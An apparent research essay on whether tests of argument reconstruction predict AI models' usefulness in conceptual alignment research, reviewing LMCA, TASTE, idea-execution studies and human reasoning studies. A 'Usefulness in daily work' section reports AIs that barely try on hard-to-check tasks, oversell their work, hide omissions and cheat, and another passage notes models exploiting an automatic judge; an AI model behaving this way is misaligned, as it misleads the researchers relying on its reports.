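The people agreed with Cooper better than the best model of 2025 did, but not overwhelmingly so.

The researchers also ran a more careful test on 52 objections to 19 positions. Four experts rated all 52 and two others rated some of them, at first without seeing one another's ratings. They then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and were told to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument, not just because others disagreed. Measured against the average final rating, the raters' errors fell from 0.081–0.127 before the discussion to 0.058–0.069 after it. GPT-5's error was 0.169. This comparison favours the humans, because every rater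 contributed to the average and had spent hours trying to persuade the others. The first table better shows how well two experts agree when they work alone.

The raters' disagreements are relevant to argument reconstruction because many were about interpretation. Large initial disagreements most often came from different interpretations of the position or the objection, or different views on how much detail an objection needs. Across the whole dataset, interpretation was perhaps the biggest source of disagreements that were hard to resolve, and it was a far bigger source than the raters' own opinions on the big philosophical questions. Raters who disagreed about whether an objection's conclusion was correct could still largely agree on how strong the objection was.

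In one case, the position text was a blog post by Oesterheld, one of the raters, about whether people should care how they reason about their own place in the world. The post concludes that this matters even for readers with a certain pragmatist outlook, and the raters debated whether that was its main conclusion or only one of several. The answer determines how central an objection is if it attacks the pragmatist principle at the start of the post. Two people could therefore agree about whether the principle is true and still rate the objection very differently.

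This is good evidence that the steps involved in reconstruction affect evaluation. If competent experts rate an objection differently because they read the text differently, a model that reads it badly will rate objections badly too. But the evidence is limited in two ways. Interpreting the objection caused more of the difficulty than interpreting the position, and a reconstruction test covers only the position. The experts were also all careful readers, so their disagreements probably came from ambiguous texts rather than poor reconstruction. When a position is ambiguous, LMCA's raters have to consider each plausible reading and give extra weight to the one under which the objection does worst. A test that compares one reconstruction with one reference doesn't measure whether a model can do that.

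Discussion brought the vast majority of large disagreements down to a gap of 0.3 or less, but three remained larger. One was about interpretation, and each side found the other's reading implausible. Another was about how far a position had already allowed for the objection. The position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households with compensation. The objection, that people have a right to choose where they live, received overall ratings from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone proposing forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice, so it isn't obvious how much the objection should count against the position.

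The third objection appealed to an intuition. It challenged the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The objector imagined two people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs the government removed at birth, and found it odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Three raters gave the objection between 0.70 and 0.78, while Emery Cooper gave it 0.35. A reconstruction wouldn't settle that disagreement, since everyone understood the argument and some people found the example more compelling than others did.

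### One main rater and recognisable styles

Cooper's 0.35 also illustrates a weakness of the dataset. A model that agrees with the experts agrees mostly with her, because she rated all but five of the 951 objections in the first version and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the second. The second version has 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 of its objections have only one rating.

Cooper and colleagues revisited ratings when two experts differed widely, and Cooper double-checked the cases where she differed most from the strongest automatic judges. On the 52-objection test, checking reduced her error against the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Most of the benefit seemed to come from looking again rather than from seeing the models' judgments. These checks address carelessness fairly well but shared assumptions less well, because the people who cross-checked her ratings were mostly her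 collaborators. The researchers accept that different raters might have given different results.

Style is the other main concern. Model-written objections in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. The researchers warn that a model could probably do well on LMCA "in meaningless ways" by using such patterns. Niven and Kao exposed the same problem with BERT, which did well on missing premises by relying on the word "not". LMCA's raters couldn't see who had written an objection, but they could often guess.

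A later experiment tested how much of a model's agreement with the experts depends on style. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on LMCA's ratings. They asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first, and averaged the digits, weighted by the probability it gave each. They split the objections into training and test sets in five different ways, and the trained model beat the original on the test set every time. It closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8.

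Exact figures were published for one of the five divisions, where the ranking error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three passes through the training examples. It fell to 0.0532 after twelve passes, although that run used only 262 training objections instead of 343.

Most of the improvement was on weak objections. The original model had given far too high scores to objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, especially if a model had written them.

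| Weak objections in one test set | Number | Original model's average rating | Original model gave 0.9 or more | Trained model gave 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by a person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have treated fluent, confident prose as a sign of good reasoning. If so, training might only have taught it to give that style less credit. LMCA's construction could also explain part of the difference between the two rows. Automatic judges helped select the model-written objections, so the weak ones tend to be those that such judges overrate.

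To test whether the model had merely learned to recognise a style, the researchers had the objections reworded. The trained model kept its advantage over the original, and rewording an objection hardly changed its rating. Results were less clear when the objections were translated into Mandarin, with the trained model doing worse than the original in two of the five divisions. Longer training seems to fix this, as the error on Mandarin objections fell from 0.0980 to 0.0547 in the division with twelve passes.

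So memorised wording can't explain the improvement. The researchers point out that other superficial cues could survive a rewrite. Length is an obvious candidate, since a long objection usually stays long when reworded or translated, and the long ones written by the LMCA team are nearly always good.

The experiment also bears on whether good judgement requires reconstruction. After training on a few hundred ratings, Qwen made about half as many weighted errors when judging objections, without practising reconstruction or writing out any premises. It may still have worked out the structure of each argument internally. Writing out the reasoning also helps some models. In a small separate test, Opus 4.8's error was 0.0651 when it answered immediately and 0.0501 when it reasoned first. But if the training left Qwen's skill at reconstruction unchanged, which the researchers didn't test, then no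 reconstruction score could have predicted the difference between the trained and untrained versions.

### Current scores

LMCA now makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give a higher probability to A and B both being true than to A alone. The last 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, at 73.6 ± 2.1 out of 100.

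The LMCA part of the index now uses a correlation instead of the ranking error. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Rating every objection 0.2 too high doesn't lower a model's score. The correlation can also include positions with only one objection, which a ranking within positions has to leave out. But a score of 70 today can't be compared with an error of 0.080 in 2025.

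The experts' ratings contain some noise, so even an ideal judge wouldn't match them perfectly. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that such a judge would score about 85 on LMCA. If perfect scores are possible on the other two parts, an ideal judge would score 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91 on the whole index. A model that scored well above 85 on LMCA would presumably be matching the raters' quirks as well as their judgement.

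Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, because it would need that much to reach its total even with full marks on everything else. The best models were well below 85 in August. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. After that, it will no longer separate the strongest models, even if they reconstruct arguments very differently.

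Much of the rise probably reflects general ability, which Epoch AI estimates using LMCA and other benchmarks. But the match isn't perfect, since Claude Fable 5 did better than Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks but not on this index.

LMCA can also test whether a model can write a good objection, which is closer to what a researcher would want. If a position already has three rated objections, one model writes a fourth, and a second model rates it using the rubric and the three rated examples. Cooper and colleagues find these ratings fairly accurate and hope to add such a test to the index, which so far measures only how well models judge. Training a model to write objections that an automatic judge rates highly would be riskier. The researchers who trained Qwen expect that a model would find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

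Skill at reconstruction should matter more for writing objections than for judging them. Someone judging the objection to premise 2 of Aunt Dahlia's argument already knows which premise to examine. A model writing its own objection must first choose a premise and, if that premise is implicit, notice it. LMCA's published scores don't cover finding the premise, so they could easily show a weaker link with reconstruction than an alignment researcher would find in practice.

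## Research judgement and new ideas as the outcome to be predicted

Nobody can check whether reconstruction scores predict usefulness without some way of scoring usefulness. LMCA scores how well a model judges objections, but alignment researchers also have to choose which projects to pursue and think of ideas in the first place. Both are harder to score, and a noisy outcome can hide a real link with a test. Psychologists describe the effect with this formula:

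observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than luck. Suppose the true correlation between reconstruction and research judgement is 0.6, and the reconstruction test has a reliability of 0.8. If the measure of judgement is equally reliable, the expected correlation in a study is 0.48. If the judgement measure has a reliability of only 0.1, the expected correlation is about 0.17, which is easy to mistake for no link.

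### Whether researchers agree on a good proposal

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure research judgement in AI safety. It tests how well a model predicts which of two research proposals an AI safety researcher prefers. The benchmark started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have motivated them, then wrote new proposals to answer such questions. Several rounds of selection reduced 80 proposals per question to three, leaving 135 proposals for 45 questions.

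Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, four of them for each question. Following the rubric, they imagined that they were mentors choosing projects for two fellows with four months and $15,000 of computing a month. They gave each proposal an overall score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | An idea worthy of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher |
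| 4 | A research fellow's idea on a good day |
| 3 | A research fellow's ordinary idea |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, but weak for a person |
| 1 | A typical language model's idea |

Only 20 of the 1,071 scores were 5s, and another 130 were 4s.

Under the rubric, raters ignored problems that a team could easily fix, such as a poor choice of dataset, and marked down ideas that added nothing to a well-known paper. If they knew that someone was already working on an idea in private, they did not mark it down for that. This is fair to the model, which had no access to that work, but the idea would still be of little use to a researcher who knew about it. Similarly, LMCA's raters imagine a reader who has never thought of any objections. Both datasets therefore measure the quality of an idea rather than its value to a particular researcher.

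The researchers first rated the proposals alone, with 90 minutes for every five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair that rated the same proposals. The table shows how often they agreed; guessing would produce 50% agreement.

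| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

So experienced researchers initially agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but it did when the researcher was strongly confident afterwards. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores didn't have this effect, producing only 57% agreement. Perhaps the discussions helped researchers recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence. However, the 68% comes from 58 comparisons.

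For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference on 77% of the resulting 92 pairs. Most pairs combine proposals from different questions, which the same people hadn't necessarily rated, so the estimate often compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

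The 77% applies only to pairs in which somebody saw a large difference, and experts would presumably agree less about the closer choices that research teams often face. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 preferences, so a model could do well by matching their tastes alone. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion, which is a reasonable worry about a six-minute reading.

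A small trial suggests that even carefully chosen proposals may not impress other experts. In December 2025, the team had a model write 40 proposals, picked the two they liked best, and entered them in the real selection for the Fellows Program without saying that a model had written them. Nobody noticed, and the two proposals ranked 37th and last out of 74.

### What the researchers disagreed about

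If researchers disagree mainly because they misread proposals, skill at reconstructing arguments should matter a great deal for judging proposals. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
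| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading and confusing text together account for 23%, while expectations and weights account for 44%. A good reconstruction of a proposal might include the premise that a technique will generalise, but two researchers with different experience could still disagree about whether it will.

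In one discussion, the researchers disagreed about a plan to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty because it did little more than what the question asked for. They understood the plan and each other's views, but still ranked it differently after talking it over.

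Since interpretation was a major source of disagreement among LMCA's raters, reconstruction should help more with judging objections than with judging research proposals like those in TASTE. But TASTE's proposals are all for empirical research, and disagreements about conceptual proposals might be more like those in LMCA. Judging a proposal to clarify what it means for an AI to be honest, for example, would depend less on forecasts about training techniques and more on exactly what its author meant.

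### Models that score close to chance

Nineteen models took the test in August 2026. Fable 5 scored highest with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest with 41%. Only Fable 5's score was distinguishable from guessing, and only narrowly. Claude Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index that month, scored 51%.

These scores are too noisy to show which models have better research judgement. Their standard deviation is 5.1 percentage points. If all nineteen models had guessed at random on 92 pairs, the expected standard deviation would be

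√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 points. Luck could therefore account for all of the variation. Some of it may still be real, because models that share biases would differ less by luck than independent guessers would. Fable 5, for instance, improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. But as a ranking of these nineteen models, TASTE probably has a reliability close to zero. By the formula above, reconstruction scores would hardly correlate with it even if they tracked research judgement perfectly.

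More labels would reduce the noise. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, with the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. It has over ten times as many items as TASTE, without the expense of recruiting raters. But the reviewers had read the finished papers, so their scores also reflect how well the researchers carried out the projects.

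Many of the models' mistakes on TASTE seem to have had little to do with comprehension. When two proposals answered the same question, models often preferred the one that answered it more directly, even though their instructions included the researchers' rubric, under which directness should not count. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs.

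Baig and colleagues also asked those five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' preferences correlated with their importance judgements at 0.56 to 0.83, but those judgements had little relation to the researchers' preferences. Their novelty judgements correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but had little effect on the models' own preferences. So the models could recognise a quality that the researchers valued, but gave it too little weight. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) mentions a similar finding that models reviewing papers concentrate on technical validity and focus less on novelty than experts do. A model could have this fault even if it reconstructed every argument perfectly.

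### How ideas fared once people carried them out

Empirical proposals are useful for testing judgement because people can carry them out and see whether they were any good. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* found that experts in natural language processing (NLP) judged a model's ideas more novel than those of human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether such ideas led to better research.

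Forty-three researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea. Nineteen of the ideas came from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers didn't know which kind they had. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after the ideas were carried out.

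| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas scored higher on every measure when judged on paper but lower on every measure after the projects were done, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be luck. The difference in how far the two sets of scores fell is much less likely to be luck.

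The first reviewers had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be publishable if the experiments showed significant improvements. Some impressive plans also turned out to be impractical. One of the model's ideas was to have native speakers of several languages judge a system's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who received the idea used an automatic judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judges. In total, researchers replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation in six of the model's ideas and none of the human ideas, but leaving those six out didn't change the main result.

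The people assigned the model's ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for the other group. But reviewers found their code just as good and their projects just as faithful to the original idea, so lack of effort probably explains little of the drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, and all the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models. The experiment is therefore better evidence about ratings given to ideas before anyone carries them out than about what models can do now.

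For most measures, Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation between an idea's scores before and after it was carried out. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. This is a problem for validating a reconstruction test against ratings of ideas that haven't been carried out. If reconstruction scores correlated at 0.5 with those ratings, and the ratings correlated at 0.3 with results, then reconstruction scores would correlate with results at only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, assuming they had no other connection with results.

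More recent models also struggle to tell in advance which of their ideas will be worthwhile. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six frontier models read seven recent NLP papers, propose small follow-up experiments and rank them. A separate system then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. The judges considered 194 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also non-obvious and an advance beyond the original paper. The proposing models' top choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than the experiment each model had listed first.

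Scoring ideas one at a time also misses repetition. Ten proposals could each earn a 4 from an expert and together be worth little more than one, if all ten are variations on the same idea. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* compares the range of models' ideas with the range in published papers, and finds that the models' ideas cluster around fewer kinds of opportunity.

### Definitions and counterexamples

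Nobody can carry out a conceptual idea the way Si and colleagues' volunteers carried out experiments. The nearest equivalent is to let critics attack it and see what survives. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models do this, starting with simple definitions of 20 concepts, including friend, expert and lying. One copy of a model described a case that the definition got wrong, another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated.

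The first definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". A model replied with a counterexample, a professional poker player who is stressed and not enjoying the match. All five human raters accepted the counterexample, since poker is still a game even when a player isn't having fun. This is a small piece of original conceptual work, because neither the player nor the stress was in the text.

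The raters, two authors and three philosophy graduate students, accepted an average of 32% of 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same set when it acted as judge. In 96 of the 108 cases where a rater and Opus disagreed, Opus accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it.

Reconstruction would have helped with only some of the failures. One definition described neighbours as living in "close proximity", and the model's counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour might be two miles away. The raters rejected this because two miles can be close in the countryside. The model had read the definition too narrowly, and careful reconstruction might have prevented the mistake. Another counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the model classed as a game but four of the five raters did not. The model had read that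 definition correctly, but its use of the concept differed from that of most raters. The published figures combine these two kinds of failure, so they can't show how many mistakes better reading would prevent.

Longer games didn't produce better definitions. In chains of 50 rounds that mixed three models, definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95 and increasingly resembled lists of exceptions. Their accuracy, as rated by Opus 4.5, stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%, and these percentages are probably too high, since Opus accepted about twice as many counterexamples as people did. Opus did better when it played alone, but its counterexamples also got worse as the game went on.

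Part of the decline is unsurprising, because flaws become harder to find once someone has fixed the obvious ones. Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the same game, so it isn't clear that philosophers would do better over fifty quick rounds. Philosophers have improved their definitions of difficult concepts, but over much longer periods.

The raters also often disagreed about whether a counterexample was valid, with agreement between pairs ranging from κ = 0.10 to 0.38. Kierans and colleagues' automatic judge agreed more closely than that with a human rater when matching premises. The game is still one of the more practical ways to measure whether a model can produce something new, because a counterexample is short and someone can judge it in a minute or two. But a study would need several human raters for each counterexample, since a model that accepts counterexamples too readily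 would reward the wrong players.

### Usefulness in daily work

Researchers mostly judge a model's usefulness by working with it. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* says that most people probably rely on such experience for research that is hard to verify. When its author asks a model for a new idea or an experimental design, the result often needs major changes.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a much more detailed account, based mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Its author finds that AIs "seem to barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual and writing tasks. On difficult projects more generally, the AIs oversell their work and don't mention what they left out. The author often thought a project was going well and only later discovered how little the AI had achieved.

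If this is right, even a model that reconstructs arguments very well may not use that skill when it matters. A reconstruction test is short and has clear instructions, so a model probably makes a proper attempt at it. An open-ended request to find what is wrong with a research plan makes it easier to produce something that only looks thorough. Where low effort is the main obstacle, a better prompt, such as Alharbi's instruction to verify, might help a researcher more than a model with a higher reconstruction score would.

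The account also casts doubt on automatic measures of usefulness. The author had a second AI review the first one's work, and its assessments correlated surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs in which the first AI cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better. Validating a reconstruction test against such reviews could therefore favour models that are good at appearing useful.

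This is one person's experience, mostly with very demanding tasks and with models that newer ones have since surpassed. The author gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year for comparable work, but thought they would very likely persist in work where experts often disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing it, which describes most conceptual alignment research. The post is also a documented case of AI helping, since the author acknowledges that Opus 4.6 contributed significantly more to writing it than AI had to earlier posts.

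Surveys cover more people but depend on respondents' estimates of what they would have done without AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median worker reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR saw reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. In November, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported on METR's investigation of Anthropic. Staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the same period, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

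The gap between 12 and two doesn't prove that the staff exaggerated, since a person's output differs from a company's rate of progress. But METR has long been wary of such numbers. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) considered the staff survey weak evidence, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty people have giving calibrated answers.

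Another difficulty is that people change what they do once they have AI. METR distinguishes the effect on old tasks, the effect on new tasks and the effect on the value of the work. Suppose a researcher used to spend eight hours a week summarising two long papers and now summarises twenty in the same time. Output has risen tenfold, but if only the original two papers mattered, the researcher has saved no time, and could have saved about seven hours by using AI to summarise just those two.

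None of these surveys isolates conceptual work or judgement. The closest finding is from METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is consistent with AI being a very productive assistant while people still make the most important decisions, but training models is very different from conceptual alignment research.

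Someone who has just answered a research question can better judge an AI's work on it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) uses such people as judges in "shadow evaluations". AI agents work on the question behind an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and its authors then review the results. In the first two cases, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires and responded unimaginatively when their research designs fell short.

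According to the paper, ordinary peer review is a poor substitute, because a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones a conference accepts. Two shadow evaluations are far too few to rank models, and both concerned empirical research, but the method doesn't depend on experiments. Someone who has written an unpublished argument about alignment could judge whether a model, given only the question, had found the same crux or a better one.

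## Evidence from tests of human reasoning

Psychologists tested how well people analyse arguments long before anyone gave such tests to AI models. They can also recruit hundreds of people, while researchers testing models have perhaps a few dozen to choose from, many of them closely related. The psychologists' studies give preliminary evidence of how strongly skill at recognising an argument's structure correlates with skill at judging its quality, and of whether either skill predicts success outside the test.

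### Structure and judgement in German students

The most useful data come from *The ability to evaluate arguments in scientific texts* (Münchow, Richter and colleagues, 2019). In this study, 225 students, most of them in psychology or teacher training, took a test of argument structure, a test of judging arguments and part of a standard test of verbal intelligence.

*Verstehen von Argumenten in wissenschaftlichen Texten* ("Understanding arguments in scientific texts"), by Münchow, Richter and colleagues (2018), describes the structure test, which uses eight texts of about 100 words and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of an argument. In this model, reasons support a claim, a *warrant* explains why they support it, *backing* supports the warrant, and a restriction limits the claim. Students match each part to a numbered sentence or answer that the part doesn't occur. They identified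 restrictions 96% of the time, reasons 80%, backing 70%, claims 67% and warrants 59%. The warrant is the part of the model closest to an implicit premise, since writers often leave it out.

The main claim in one text is that self-control predicts success at school and that children should train it as early as possible. The reason given is a study of 653 children, in which those who had put off eating one biscuit to get two had better cognitive and social skills ten years later. This is followed by a claim that success at school matters for later careers, support for that claim, and a concession that other things also affect how children develop.

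The argument about children who can wait for a second biscuit relies on the unstated premise that training children to wait would help them. A sceptic would probably object that the children who can wait may do well for other reasons, such as a calmer home, so training might not help. A student can label every sentence in the text correctly without noticing the missing premise. The test therefore measures only part of argument reconstruction, because it doesn't require students to write down missing premises.

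The judgement test contains 30 short arguments within two longer texts, and ten of the arguments are flawed. One flawed argument is that a theory of self-awareness was proved "beyond doubt" because people sitting in front of a mirror rated themselves more highly than people without one. Students first marked each argument as plausible or implausible, then chose a fallacy from a list of five for those they had marked implausible. They got 74% of the plausibility judgements right, but chose the correct fallacy for only 36% of the flawed arguments.

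Students who did well on structure tended to do better on both parts of the judgement test. But they also tended to have higher verbal intelligence, which helps with everything here. The usual way to allow for this is a partial correlation, which estimates how two measures x and y would correlate among people with the same score on a third measure z:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

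For structure and naming fallacies, with verbal intelligence as z, the formula gives (0.43 − 0.40 × 0.52) / √((1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.52²)) ≈ 0.28. The table shows the formula's results for the correlations that Münchow and colleagues published. Positive numbers mean that better test scores go with better grades.

| Measures | Correlation | At equal verbal intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and judging plausibility | 0.34 | 0.23 |
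| Structure and naming fallacies | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Structure and university grades | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Naming fallacies and university grades | 0.46 | 0.34 |

There is a modest link between structure and judgement that verbal intelligence doesn't explain. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.28 means that, of two students, the one better at structure would also be better at naming fallacies about 59% of the time. Noise in the tests makes these figures too low. But verbal tasks don't capture all of general ability, which may still explain some of the correlation left in the last column. The exact scoring also matters, since the correlation in the German paper is 0.26 instead of 0.34 for the same students.

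The figures for grades are less certain, because only 77 students, all in psychology, reported theirs. The true correlation between structure and grades could be between about 0 and 0.4. Still, naming fallacies was clearly the better predictor. When fallacy naming replaces verbal intelligence in the formula, the correlation between structure and grades drops to zero, which means that structure scores did not help predict grades once fallacy-naming scores were known.

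That is only weak evidence against using reconstruction as a proxy. Psychology grades depend on many things besides argument, and the structure test didn't involve finding unstated premises, which is the part of reconstruction most likely to help a critic.

### Students and working psychologists

An earlier experiment from the same research group compared 20 first-year psychology students with 20 psychologists who had a doctorate or were close to one. The psychologists identified 66% of the parts of an argument, and the students identified 42%. The psychologists judged plausibility correctly 81% of the time, and the students did so 71% of the time.

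Across both groups, the two scores correlated at 0.47. Some of that correlation comes from mixing beginners with professionals, who would probably do better on any test of academic reading. Removing the difference between the groups leaves a correlation of about 0.36, close to the 0.34 among the 225 students. The sample is small, so the close match is partly luck. But mixing weak and strong models can inflate a correlation in the same way.

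The participants also thought aloud while judging some of the arguments. The psychologists checked whether the reason supported the claim in 47% of their judgements and the students in 12%, with the students relying more on intuition. Judgements that included this check were right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the others, and the check accounted for part of the psychologists' advantage. They also took longer, about 34 seconds per statement compared with 24.

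A reader has to know which sentence is the reason and which is the claim before checking the link between them, so the structure test measures a skill that checking requires. It doesn't measure whether the reader will check. Alharbi's one-sentence instruction to verify made model reviewers catch more errors, which suggests that models, too, can check more than they do unprompted.

### Subject matter and kinds of flaw

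A test on other topics can predict usefulness in alignment research only if the skill it measures is fairly independent of subject. *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* (2023) offers some support for this independence. It tested 267 future teachers and 56 business students on arguments about education, economics and sustainability. If these skills depended on subject knowledge, the future teachers should have had an advantage on education and the business students on economics. The analysis found no such dependence for recognising either argument structure or fallacies. However, all three subjects are easier for an outsider to follow than most alignment research.

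The same study found that spotting fallacies involves more than one ability. Formal fallacies and overgeneralisations formed one group, and irrelevant and circular arguments another. The study's explanation is that in the first group the conclusion doesn't follow logically and the evidence for it is weak, whereas a circular argument has only the second fault. "The agent is safe because it poses no danger" is logically valid because its premise restates its conclusion.

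Reconstruction tests that use logic software can fail to detect circular reasoning. The solver in GAAR, Ryu and colleagues' reconstruction system, would accept a circular argument because its premises do imply its conclusion. A model could learn to produce reconstructions that pass the solver and still be poor at recognising when an argument assumes its conclusion.

### Teaching people to map arguments

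The students in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) did something much closer to reconstruction. In a 12-week seminar at Princeton, they diagrammed arguments from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. They put each claim in a box beneath the claim it supported, and used dashed borders for unstated premises. They worked in groups of two or three, then spent about five and a half hours a week on further diagrams, with detailed feedback.

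Students answered logical reasoning questions before and after the seminar. The questions came from the LSAT, the law school admission exam that also supplied many of ReClor's questions. The 105 seminar students got an average of 2.6 more questions right the second time, while 56 other Princeton students improved by about 0.5. The difference between the groups was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for an educational experiment.

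Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students to the seminar at random, and the seminar group started 1.5 questions behind. People with low first scores tend to improve on a second test anyway, because some of them were unlucky the first time, so the unadjusted comparison probably overestimates the seminar's benefit. After adjusting for first scores, they still found a benefit of 1.5 questions, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.3, on questions the seminar hadn't taught.

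The seminar also seems to have helped with longer work. A grader who didn't know who had written each essay compared 15 essays from the seminar with 44 from a large introductory philosophy course, on the same readings and topics. The seminar essays scored higher for structure, for presenting the arguments accurately and for understanding them. The largest difference was in understanding, at 7.5 compared with 5.8. But none of these scores measured whether the student had found a good objection or had a new idea.

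It also isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the diagrams. The comparison students had no equally intensive course in analysing arguments without diagrams, and the seminar offered small groups, hard texts and a lot of individual attention. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and were already running laboratory experiments to separate the causes. They also compared groups of students, so we can't tell from their results whether the students who drew the best diagrams improved most, which would be the human equivalent of reconstruction scores predicting something.

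Shorter courses have had less success in improving related skills. In an online trial, 29 German students took two courses of about an hour each, one on argument structure and one on judging arguments, in either order. The structure course did not improve how well students judged arguments. Among those who took it first, judging scores fell by seven percentage points, though the second version of the test may have been harder.

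*Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students* separates correlation from transfer more clearly. Among 149 students, those who were better at avoiding common reasoning errors at the start of the experiment were also better at evaluating arguments, with a correlation of 0.30. A short course on biases and rational decisions then made students better at avoiding those errors than a course on reading strategies did, but no better at evaluating arguments. Both groups improved at evaluating arguments, perhaps because they had practised on the first test. Preliminary results from another 108 students were similar.

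A correlation of 0.30 is close to the one between structure and judging plausibility. So even if a correlation of this size is real and repeatable, it does not show that training one skill will improve another. The twelve-week seminar may have succeeded because it was longer or because it taught students to question arguments as well as map them.

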